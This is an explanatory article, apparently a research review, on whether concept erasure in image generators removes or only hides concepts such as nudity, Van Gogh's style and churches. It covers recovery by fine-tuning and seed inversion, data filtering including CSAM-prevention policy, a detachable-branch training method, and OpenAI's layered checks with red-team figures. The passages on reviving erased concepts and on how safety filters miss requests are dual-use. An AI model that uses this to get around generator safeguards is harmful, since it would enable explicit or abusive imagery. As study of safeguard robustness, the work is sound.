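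The further training included none of the forgotten images, so the unlearned classifiers must have retained something about them. This is the clearest evidence that unlearning can hide information without removing it. Siddiqui could also use the distance that unlearning had moved a classifier's parameters to predict how well the classifier would resist recovery, which supports Liu and Zhang's explanation. But these classifiers had unlearned particular images, which is a different task from unlearning a whole concept, such as churches.

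George (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, took a similar approach with image generators. The study trained models edited to erase concepts such as golf balls and Van Gogh's style on ten other concepts, one after another, to see whether the erased one returned. Some of the ten were closely related to the erased concept, such as other artistic movements. If Van Gogh's style returns after training on a related style, the new pictures may have helped bring it back.

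Some edits are also easier to reverse than others. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports two kinds of forgetting in edited generators: one where a few images quickly bring the concept back, and one where recovery is harder. The suggested explanation is that the first kind of edit hides the concept without replacing it, while the second substantially changes what the model has learned about related data. If that is right, the argument from reversibility applies to some edits much more than others. ESD and UCE both work from the concept's name, although one version of ESD is meant to suppress a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. VisualErase instead trains the denoiser on altered pictures, so Liu and Zhang's results may not apply to edits of that type.

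### Working backwards from a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) looked for erased concepts without training the models further. Testers normally pick the starting noise, called a seed, at random and see what the model generates from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues instead took a picture of the erased concept and worked backwards to a seed from which the edited model would generate it. This requires access to the model's parameters. They reasoned that if the concept were gone, no reasonably likely seed should reproduce the picture well.

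The calculation of likelihood is fairly simple. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a seed consists of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a seed z with k numbers, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL = (k/2) × log(2π) + ½ × (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²)

A higher NLL means a less likely seed. For a seed of only two numbers, the first term is about 1.84, so (1, −1) scores 2.84 and the much less likely (3, −3) scores 10.84. Nearly all full-sized random seeds score close to 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 91. A good seed has a typical score, not the lowest one. A seed of all zeros has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, but the model makes poor images from it because its training never included such noise.

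Even seeds for ordinary photographs don't score quite like random noise when researchers recover them this way. The team therefore compared two distances:

relative distance = distance of the concept's seeds from random seeds ÷ distance of ordinary photographs' seeds from random seeds

A relative distance of 1 means that the concept is as easy to reach as an ordinary photograph, and a high value means that the edit has made it harder to reach. In the paper's illustration, random seeds average 23,200, seeds for ordinary photographs 24,900 and seeds for a concept 25,900. The concept is therefore 2,700 from the random average and the photographs are 1,700 from it, and the relative distance is 2.49. The published values correspond to the ratio of the squared gaps. If the concept's seeds averaged 34,400 instead, the relative distance would be about 43, which the team would count as much better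 erasure.

They applied the test to nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn and Kumari and colleagues' method, and to six concepts, though not in every combination. They measured the quality of each reconstruction in decibels. At 25 decibels, the threshold for good quality, a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the full brightness range. At 34 decibels it is off by about 2%. In the supplement, Rusanovsky and colleagues give the results for the unedited model as well:

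| Concept | Quality, unedited model | Quality, edited models | Relative distance, unedited model | Relative distance, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.1–34.3 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Church | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
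| Van Gogh | 27.6 | 27.2–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Editing barely changed the quality of the reconstructions. It also did not consistently make the concepts less likely, and in many cases the relative distance fell.

The team also found that many seeds can lead to nearly the same picture. Starting the search from unrelated photographs, they found at least ten widely separated seeds for each of five pictures per concept. In a model edited with ESD to remove the concept of garbage trucks, they found 1,000 seeds for a single picture of a garbage truck. A developer could not realistically fix this by blocking seeds one at a time.

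In this wider search, some edits did make pictures harder to reach. After ESD, the relative distance rose from 2.94 to 4.47 for churches and from 4.89 to 6.57 for Van Gogh, but the edited model could still produce both.

The concept's seeds are "likely" only in comparison with other recovered seeds. In one model edited to forget nudity, they had an average NLL of 24,400, about 12 standard deviations above the average for random seeds, while the seeds for ordinary photographs averaged 24,900. Someone who starts from random noise would therefore practically never come across one of the concept's seeds. The formula also ignores the order of the numbers in a seed, so shuffling them leaves the NLL unchanged even though the model would draw something else. A recovered seed could contain a faint imprint of the picture it came from and still score like ordinary noise.

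### Memory or general drawing skill?

Rusanovsky and colleagues count a model as remembering a concept if it can generate that concept at all, whether it learned the concept in training or can work it out from other things it learned. Their results show memory by that definition. But a model that had never seen a church might also reproduce a supplied photograph of one, using what it learned about stone, windows and sky. This would show a general ability to draw, even though the model had no concept of a church for an edit to remove.

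Some of the figures suggest that the test reflects a model's general ability to reproduce images. The quality scores depend on texture, with Van Gogh and churches scoring low because brushstrokes and brickwork are hard to reproduce, while smooth skin and open sky score high. The relative distances also vary widely in the unedited model, from 0.52 for the tench to 2.17 for parachutes, although that model still has both concepts. AdvUnlearn, which trains a model against inputs that revive the concept, gets almost the same quality scores as no edit at all. Either even the sturdier edits leave the concept intact, or this test can't detect what they change.

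The team checked that the method can't reproduce every image. They cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and asked a model edited to forget churches to reproduce the result, but the reconstruction reached only 15 decibels. A second test used a picture generated from an extremely unlikely seed, and the reconstruction reached 19.64 decibels. The method does fail on these images, but both look very unlike photographs, and a model with good general drawing skills and no memory of churches would probably fail on them too.

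A better control would be a realistic picture of something the model never saw, such as a distinctive object invented after its developers collected the training data. A second generator, trained from scratch without pictures of churches, would be better still. The edited models reproduce pictures of churches at about 28.7 decibels. If the generator trained without churches also reached 28.7, the test would be measuring general skill. If it reached only 20, the edited models would almost certainly have kept something specific to churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues ran neither comparison.

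They repeated the test on Flux, a newer generator, with a version of UCE adapted to it. Quality was again almost unchanged, at 35.76 decibels for nudity, compared with 35.77 before the edit. But other researchers had already found that this version of UCE doesn't erase concepts effectively, so the result is little evidence of whether a successful edit of a newer model would hide a concept or remove it.

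*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) also worked backwards from pictures, but counted how often the erased concept reappeared. The concept came back more than half the time in nearly every category when the edited model's parameters were accessible, and in most categories when they weren't. The problem therefore isn't limited to a few methods. The same question remains open, though, because the seeds still come from pictures of the concept.

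### Replies from the developers of erasure

Some developers claimed only to break the link between words and images. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), which presents one of the nine methods Rusanovsky and colleagues tested, defines forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", so that the model keeps as much of its general ability as possible. By that standard, an edit succeeds if ordinary prompts no longer produce the concept. The standard doesn't cover people who retrain the model or calculate a special seed from a picture they already have.

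This reply is fair when the concern is ordinary users. Many people might see an explicit picture they didn't ask for, and very few of them will fine-tune a model. But the reply doesn't defend stronger claims, such as Gandikota and colleagues' statement that users with the parameters could not circumvent ESD. Liu and Zhang's models produced the erased objects again after new training, even if they learned some of what they produced from that training.

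The reply also fits poorly with a common reason for editing parameters, which *Set You Straight* (2025) repeats: such edits are more secure in models anyone can download. That is true if someone only deletes a few lines of code, but not if they train the model further.

Other developers accept that a determined person may recover the concept, so they try to make recovery harder. *AEGIS* reports an edit that lowers the success rate of recovery attempts by about 5% for nudity and 24% for Van Gogh's style, with little effect on other concepts. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran, 2026) explicitly aims to slow relearning, using a method that reverses training on the unwanted data and adds noise. The delay may be useful even if the concept is still in the model, because some people will give up.

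The extra work of retraining a model to recover a concept gives less protection when the model is open-weight, because one person can do it and share the result as an adaptor. Everyone else then only has to download a small file, whereas having to retrain the model themselves would put many of them off, even if the work were modest.

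## The view that the concept must be dealt with during training

An edit starts from a model that has already learned the concept, so critics can always ask how much of it is left. Some developers try to avoid that question by dealing with the concept during training, usually by filtering pictures of it out of the training data. A newer proposal is to train on all the pictures but confine what the model learns about the concept to one part of the network, then detach that part.

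A model can't reproduce pictures that were filtered out of its training data, and someone who downloads it finds no safeguard to switch off, because the safeguard was the choice of data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared the data for its 2022 image generator, adds a practical reason to filter. A developer who filters out too much can train the model further later, but removing something a model has learned is much harder. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it on what was filtered out.

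### How developers filter a dataset

Filtering starts with a definition of the concept, and the details of that definition affect what a model can still learn. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) defines a concept by a property, such as being under 18, and a rule for deciding whether an image shows something with that property. The paper's definition of a child covers paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of the body, because a model can learn a shape from a sculpture as well as from a photograph.

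Next, developers have to label the images. A training set often contains hundreds of millions, far too many for people to check, so developers train a classifier on a small hand-labelled sample and run it on the rest. OpenAI did this for *GLIDE* (2021), an early text-to-image model, because it wanted to release a version that could not draw people. It labelled several thousand random images according to whether they contained people, used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to turn three crops of each image into numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to the averages. An early version of the classifier missed some people in poor light or partly hidden. Switching to a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches fixed the cases OpenAI had found.

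The classifier gives each image a score, and developers drop every image that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose a dataset of 1 million images includes 10,000 violent ones. With a low threshold, the classifier might flag 99% of the violent images and 4% of the others. With a high threshold, it might flag 90% and 0.5%:

| Threshold | Violent images dropped | Violent images left in | Harmless images dropped |
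|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 39,600 |
| High | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,950 |

OpenAI chose low filter thresholds for DALL·E 2 because it cared more about removing all the bad images than keeping all the good ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content rules. The low threshold in the example similarly removes about 5% of the images, and four out of five of them are harmless.

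Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, OpenAI improved the classifier by choosing which images people should label next. To find harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged, OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly every bad image, then had people label the flagged images. To find bad images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known bad images they tended to miss. It then searched the full dataset for similar images and had people label those.

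Even a careful check can't show that a filter caught everything. The GLIDE team tested the people filter on another 1,024 images and found no people when they looked through the ones it had passed. Even if all 1,024 had passed, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the remaining images contained people. In a dataset of 300 million, that could still be almost 900,000 images.

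Developers can also search the captions. Creţu and colleagues describe how the compilers of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by searching for keywords and by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM.

Finally, developers train the model from scratch on the remaining images. They usually train only the denoiser and use a ready-made text encoder and image compressor, as Microsoft did for Lens. Those parts may have learned from unfiltered data. The GLIDE team tested how much such a part can contribute by using a public version of CLIP, trained on unfiltered data, to steer their filtered model. The pair produced some recognisable facial expressions. The quality was roughly the same when CLIP steered a different public generator, so the filtered model probably contributed little that other public models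 lacked.

### What filtering did to three generators

The released version, GLIDE (filtered), is the clearest early success for filtering. The team tried prompts designed to make it draw people and got no recognisable ones. But the model was small, with 300 million parameters compared with 3.5 billion for the full GLIDE. It also drew recycling symbols and orange triangles less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the full data, although the team had not filtered those out. They suspected that the smaller dataset was the cause. The filtered model could still fill in missing parts of pictures that users supplied, which *GLIDE* names as a remaining risk of misuse.

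The same project shows how a filter depends on the definition of what it should remove. The team searched their data for hate symbols and found very few, so they collected pictures of two symbols common in the United States and trained a classifier on those. They expected other hate symbols to remain in the data.

Creţu and colleagues accept that removing all images of people from the training data may be enough to stop users from prompting a model for harmful pictures of people, but they object that such a model is far less general than any existing commercial or open one. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data more narrowly, removing sexual and graphically violent images. To test the filters, it trained one version of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content, although OpenAI gave no figures for the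 difference.

The filters also unintentionally changed what the model drew for the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered version had drawn more men than women, but the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased.

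OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered dataset or the filtered one, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In OpenAI's illustration, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, which restores the balance. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories, such as dogs, instead of reproducing the filter's decisions.

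With these weights, the change in the frequency of both "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. But the method can only give more weight to images that the filter kept, so it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women. An early version could still produce sexual content, so OpenAI also screened prompts and finished pictures. A company that runs its own service can use a looser training filter because it has other ways to catch harmful images.

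Stability AI did not have that option with Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model released in November 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B and had scores from a detector for explicit content. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that Stability AI had to block either images of children or pornography, because allowing both would be disastrous.

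Some users called the filter censorship. Creative Bloq quotes one who thought the choice to generate explicit content "should be in the hands of the end user", and others complained that the new model was worse than the old one. Users also found that asking for the style of Greg Rutkowski, a popular fantasy artist, no longer worked. Many assumed Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque denies this and says the results changed because the company switched to a different text encoder. If he is right, Rutkowski's name stopped working even though his pictures were still in the training data. A concept can therefore seem filtered out when only its link to a word has weakened.

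The nudity filter had a limited effect. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, described earlier, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced about half as many pictures flagged for nudity as version 1.4, a smaller reduction than they reported for their own edit of the older model. The filter may have missed explicit images, or the model may have put nudity together from other pictures it had learned from, but the count alone doesn't show which.

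Stability AI also relaxed the filter for the next version. According to *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Microsoft's catalogue page for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the developers first trained the model for another 55,000 steps with a threshold of 0.1, which excludes any image the detector rates as even slightly likely to be unsafe. They then trained it for 155,000 more steps with a threshold of 0.98, which excludes only images rated as almost certainly unsafe. Test results for version 2.0 may therefore not apply to 2.1.

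### Keeping pictures of children apart from sexual content

Removing CSAM from the training data may not prevent a model from generating it, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, addresses this problem in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). It asks developers of open models to make their best efforts to keep images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, even though both kinds of content are lawful. Thorn expects a significant benefit, because such a model would be harder to misuse directly or to adapt for misuse. It also acknowledges that cleaning the data too thoroughly could reduce a model's other abilities.

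Developers still have to choose whether to leave sexual content or children out of the training data. Stability AI chose to filter out sexual content in 2022, before Thorn made its recommendation. Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children instead, because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define. They found that current filters for images of children gave hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none.

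Ten companies endorsed the principles behind Thorn's recommendations in April 2024: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Metaphysic and Civitai. Invoke joined them in July (Thorn, 2024). The principles are weaker than the recommendation because they commit companies to "address the risk" of having both kinds of content in the training data, but don't require them to keep the two apart.

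Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further by listing separation among the company's own commitments. The pledge about training data has no practical effect for Civitai. Civitai told Thorn for its *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* that the company only hosts other people's models and has no training data to clean.

Developers of current models also describe some filtering. Microsoft discarded pictures that were "not safe for work" before training Lens in 2026. People use that label for anything from mild nudity to pornography, so we can't tell from it alone where the company drew the line. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, which closely follows Thorn's principles, describes steps during model development to reduce the risk of CSAM.

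Thorn's 2025 progress update, *Safety by Design*, reports that leading AI companies have filtered several training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. The update relies partly on figures that the companies supplied and Thorn did not verify. Thorn also warns that ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM, and that more companies need measures against harmful combinations of concepts.

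### Training on everything, then detaching a branch

A filter drops whole images, although usually only part of an image is unwanted. A photograph of a gun also shows how light falls on metal and how a hand grips an object. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such images and separating the unwanted concept from the rest of what the model learns from them. Their method is for concepts that a developer wants to restrict from the start, such as weapons or copyrighted characters.

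The first step, called prompt decomposition, splits the caption of each training image in two. A language model turns "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand". The first caption names the restricted concept, and the second keeps everything else. The language model splits captions of permitted images in the same way.

The generator then processes the two captions separately. In its attention layers, which connect words with the picture, it has three branches, each with its own parameters. The shared branch receives the caption about everything else, whatever the image shows. The safe branch receives the names of permitted concepts, and the unsafe branch receives the names of restricted ones. Only one of those two is active for any image. At each of these layers, the program combines the results by addition:

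new picture state = old picture state + shared branch's change + active branch's change

After training, the developer detaches the unsafe branch and releases the rest.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, treating 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe. In the training data, all the safe digits are thin, while some unsafe ones are thin and others thick. For a thick 9, the unsafe branch receives "a digit 9" and the shared branch "a thick digit". For a thin 4, the safe branch receives the digit's name and the shared branch "a thin digit". The shared branch therefore learns about thickness from all ten digits but never receives their names. With the unsafe branch detached, the model draws thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data, and does not draw 5 to 9.

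Suppose two numbers describe a picture, the first for thickness and the second for the shape of the digit. For a thick 9, the shared branch adds (0.8, 0) and the unsafe branch adds (0, 0.9), giving (0.8, 0.9). For a 4, the safe branch adds (0, 0.4). Once the developer detaches the unsafe branch, "a thick 4" still gives (0.8, 0.4), but no remaining branch adds the 0.9 that makes a 9.

The method encourages this separation but does not guarantee it in a real network. The shared branch never receives the word "rifle", but during training it receives the half-drawn picture of one and could learn its shape from that. The parameters outside the attention layers have no separate branches, so they learn from every image, including the restricted ones.

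The researchers also define removal narrowly. For Batman, they want the model to lose the recognisable combination of mask, cape and suit but still be able to draw each of them. Because the finished model keeps these parts, a user might still get close to the character with a detailed description.

### Results on ImageNet

The first large test used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Sundara Rajan and colleagues allowed 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and restricted the other 869. They trained three versions of each generator from scratch: a full model on all the images, a safe-data model on the permitted images only, and a Pristine model with a detachable branch. The generators were the denoiser from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MMJiT, a newer design in which text and picture pass through the layers together, as in Lens.

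An image classifier checked whether each picture showed the requested class. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its whole prompt, and higher is better. The FID and VQAScore figures are for permitted classes only.

| Design and model | Permitted classes recognised | Restricted classes recognised | FID (lower is better) | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, full | 82% | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
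| Stable Diffusion, safe data | 80% | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion, Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT, full | 83% | 56% | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| MMJiT, safe data | 79% | 0% | 8.23 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT, Pristine | 91% | 0% | 7.32 | 0.75 |

In both designs, the Pristine model suppressed the restricted classes as well as the safe-data model did, and its pictures were much closer in quality to the full model's. When the researchers enlarged the safe-data version of MMJiT to almost as many parameters as the Pristine one, its FID and VQAScore barely changed, so a larger network does not explain the gain in quality.

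The results were more mixed when they chose 150 permitted classes at random. With the Stable Diffusion design, the Pristine model's FID lead over the safe-data model grew (11.44 against 18.32), but the classifier recognised permitted classes in only 54% of its pictures, compared with 55% for the safe-data model and 71% for the full model. With MMJiT, the Pristine model was ahead of the safe-data model on both measures, with an FID of 9.46 against 19.09 and permitted classes recognised in 39% of pictures against 25%.

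To check what the unsafe branch had learned, the team repeated the dog test with that branch switched on in place of the safe one. The classifier then recognised restricted classes in 42% of pictures from the Stable Diffusion design and 62% from MMJiT, while recognition of permitted classes fell to 4% and 0%. Because the branch had specialised in the restricted classes, a developer who releases the rest of the model would have to keep it secret, or anyone who obtained it could put it back.

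The researchers also described restricted objects without naming them, for example by calling a ladybird a small red insect with black spots. The Stable Diffusion version of Pristine produced the intended object 2.82% of the time, almost the same as the safe-data model's 2.80%. The MMJiT version did so 6.20% of the time, compared with 40.21% for the full model. Descriptions therefore led the MMJiT version to produce restricted objects more often than names did, but still not often.

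A separate measure, recall, estimates how much of the variety in a set of real pictures a generator can cover. For restricted classes in the Stable Diffusion design, recall was 9% for the safe-data model, 25% for the Pristine model and 80% for the full model. This suggests that the Pristine model keeps more from the restricted images than the safe-data model learns. This is partly intentional, since the method is meant to preserve backgrounds, lighting and materials.

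The team tested that benefit by asking for dogs made of ten materials, such as bronze and moss, that were common in restricted images but rare in permitted ones. They then scored how similar the results were to reference pictures from Qwen-Image. The full model scored 0.771, the Pristine model 0.740 and the safe-data model 0.689. In a separate comparison, moving the word "bronze" from the shared caption to the restricted one lowered the score from 0.711 to 0.681, so developers can influence what the finished model inherits by changing how they split the captions.

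### Separating early or late

The researchers also tested whether the separation had to happen from the beginning. They replaced the full MMJiT model's attention layers with the three-branch version and trained the model again on all the data. With the unsafe branch detached, this model also produced recognisable restricted classes 0% of the time, and the classifier recognised permitted classes in 86% of its pictures. But its recall for restricted classes was 54%, compared with 22% for the model that had the branches from the start.

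Sundara Rajan and colleagues conclude that late separation is weaker. The recall figures support this, but the two models did equally well on classifier accuracy, which the researchers call their primary measure of leakage. The late version also scored slightly higher on the materials test, at 0.748. The experiment therefore only moderately supports the claim that developers must separate concepts before the model learns them. Late separation also takes a lot of computation for an edit, because it repeats training on the original dataset.

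Four existing methods for suppressing concepts after training did worse when the team tried them on the 869 restricted classes in the full Stable Diffusion model. Three edit the model's parameters, and the fourth, SAFREE, intervenes only during image generation. UCE, which recalculates weights in the cross-attention layers, did best overall. The classifier still recognised restricted classes in 7% of its pictures and permitted ones in 79%, but its VQAScore was 0.31, compared with 0.68 for the full model. The other three methods left restricted classes recognisable in 24% to 30% of pictures. This was a demanding test for editing methods, since few developers would want to remove 87% of what a model can draw. It doesn't show that a branched model would beat an edit that removes only one or two concepts.

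### Results on more varied images

ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject, which makes their captions easy to split. Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore also used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million more varied image-caption pairs. They restricted 11 categories, including firearms, children, copyrighted characters, famous artworks, and ordinary things such as dogs and jeans. A model that can analyze images detected at least one of these categories in about 38% of the pairs.

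An image of the Joker holding a handgun contains two restricted concepts. Its restricted caption identifies "object_1" as the Joker and "object_2" as a handgun, and its shared caption describes object_1 holding object_2 in a dark alley. Without the restricted names, the shared caption resembles an ordinary one, so the researchers dropped the safe branch and sent permitted images through the shared branch alone. In the ImageNet test, the program also split prompts when generating images, so the shared branch never received the name of a restricted class. In the CC12M test, the shared branch received the user's whole prompt, which makes the test harder in this respect and closer to the way people use a generator.

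The team gave each model 5,500 prompts for restricted concepts and used two benchmarks, DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench, to measure how well it followed permitted prompts:

| Model | Restricted concept drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Safe data | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

The Pristine model recovered about 60% of the DPG-Bench score that the safe-data model had lost, but only about 30% of the PRISM-Bench score. It also drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the safe-data model, in about 730 pictures compared with about 320. A developer might accept that trade for jeans, but for firearms or children the extra failures could matter more than a few benchmark points. An average over all 11 categories could also hide a higher rate in one of them.

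The true rates may be higher for all three models. The researchers used a Qwen3.5 model to judge the pictures and instructed it not to count a concept if the result looked malformed, uncanny or poorly generated. A distorted but recognisable handgun could therefore count as a success for safety. They also used Qwen3.5 to label the training images, so a kind of image that it failed to recognise could stay in the safe data and then be missed again in the judging.

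The safe-data model's 5.9% is also a reminder that filtering is imperfect. The labelling may have missed some images, the model may have combined permitted concepts into restricted ones, or the judge may have made mistakes.

None of these results shows whether the Pristine model has lost the restricted concepts or only hides them. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not retrain the model after detaching the branch or run an automatic search for inputs that would bring a concept back. Their only extra probe used descriptions that avoided naming the object, and they tried it only on ImageNet.

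They have a control that most studies of erasure lack, a model of similar design trained from scratch without the restricted images. They could therefore compare how quickly the two models learn to draw a handgun.

Developers would still need to filter their training data even if this method gave good results. Thorn's principles require companies to remove CSAM from the data and report it to the authorities, so a developer can't train on it and detach the branch afterwards.

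## The view that hiding is enough when the developer controls the service

A company that runs its own image generator may not need to remove anything from the model. Explicit pictures do harm when someone sees them, shares them or uses them against the person they show. If the company keeps those pictures from leaving its service, it has protected the public, even if the model can still generate them. Evidence that an edit only hides a concept then doesn't count against the edit, because hiding the concept is the aim. OpenAI took a similar position with DALL·E 3, when it loosened the filters on its training data and screened prompts and finished pictures.

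The argument works less well for CSAM. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that possessing it is a crime in most of the world. If the service blocks a picture only after the model generates it, the picture already exists on the company's computers, so the service needs to stop the request before the model generates anything.

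### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguish removal from suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the model's output. Most "unlearning" methods for generative models are forms of suppression, including those that edit the parameters. By this classification, an edit like ESD and a filter on finished pictures both suppress content, one within the model and the other after it has produced an image. Bogen and colleagues think such edits have more in common with alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants, than with forgetting. A model trained to refuse certain requests also retains the information it learned.

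Suppressing information does not remove it, because it can stay in the model's parameters and surface when someone uses the model in an unusual way. The difference can matter in law, since an output filter would probably not satisfy a statute that required a developer to delete someone's data from the training set. For illegal training images, such as CSAM, the group thinks removal may be necessary, though not sufficient.

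Removal does not achieve suppression either, since the model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw him. Bogen and colleagues give another example, CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers left out unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character still appeared in personal photographs in the training data, and the model can draw something like him. To prevent that, the developers would have had to decide which other pictures to exclude. For Spider-Man, developers could go as far as removing all comic books, spiders and human figures, but the model would then lose far more than Spider-Man.

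Users can also supply information that a model lacks. In one of the group's examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and other details, and the model infers something private about that person's health from what it learned about similar people. An image editor has a simpler form of the same weakness, because a user can upload a photograph of a private individual whose face was never in the training data.

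A filter also has to recognise a concept to block it. A developer who removes Spider-Man from a generator may therefore still need a second network, trained on pictures of Spider-Man, to check the generator's images. Removing all information about him from the whole service might be impossible. This matters little for a hosted service, since users can't use the checking network to generate images.

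Bogen and colleagues don't consider suppression a complete solution either. They expect filters to make mistakes, and they point out that people can misuse a harmless-looking output in ways no filter can anticipate. Their argument supports the modest view that suppression can be enough when the goal concerns outputs and the developer accepts some failures.

### The layers of a hosted service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several checks on each request. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the service to undress her. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses if the request violates them. If the request gets through, a second model examines the prompt and the photograph together, so it can catch a harmful edit even when the photograph is innocent. If that model also lets the request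 through, the generator makes the image, and the second model checks the result before the user sees it.

Other safeguards operate before and after these checks. OpenAI filters explicit material out of its training data. Runway tries to keep sexual content involving adults or minors out of its training sets, and tests each model before release "to the extent legally permissible". A company can't freely test whether its model produces CSAM, because the test itself could create illegal pictures. OpenAI also adds a record of origin and an invisible watermark to finished pictures. These marks don't prevent harm, but they can help people later recognise a picture as AI-generated.

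OpenAI has checked uploaded files with hash matching, which compares each file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and with a classifier from Thorn that looks for new ones. Hash matching can't recognise a picture that a generator has just made, because nobody has recorded its fingerprint yet.

The developer of a hosted service can also detect attempts at misuse and act against the user. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT warnings for people who try to find abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the service removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the user to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. An edit inside a model can't do any of this, so someone who fails to get a picture from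 an edited model can keep trying.

OpenAI reports CSAM and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A report can include the material and information about the user and the child. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or picture, so the number of reports doesn't equal the number of offenders.

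Hosted models also reach people through other companies' products, so a user's protection may depend on both the company that hosts the model and the company that makes the product. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers of such products to plan for misuse from the earliest stage, because safeguards are harder to add later.

Several imperfect checks can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail on different requests. Suppose a prompt check misses 10 of 100 harmful requests, and a picture check misses a tenth of the resulting pictures. One harmful picture gets through. But if the requests that the first check misses are also hard for the second, so that it misses half of them, five get through. OpenAI uses the same model to examine inputs and finished pictures, so both checks may well miss some of the same requests.

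### How often unsafe pictures get through

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce pictures that break its rules. These are the results for the larger of its two new models:

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
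| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The service relied on blocking most for sexual prompts. This doesn't prove that the model could have drawn all the blocked pictures, since the service may have stopped many of the requests before the model drew anything. Excluding prompts that ended in a harmless picture, about 0.6% of the sexual prompts got through, compared with about 22% of those about wrongdoing. One possible reason is that nudity is visible in a picture, while a picture's connection to a crime often depends on what someone plans to do with it.

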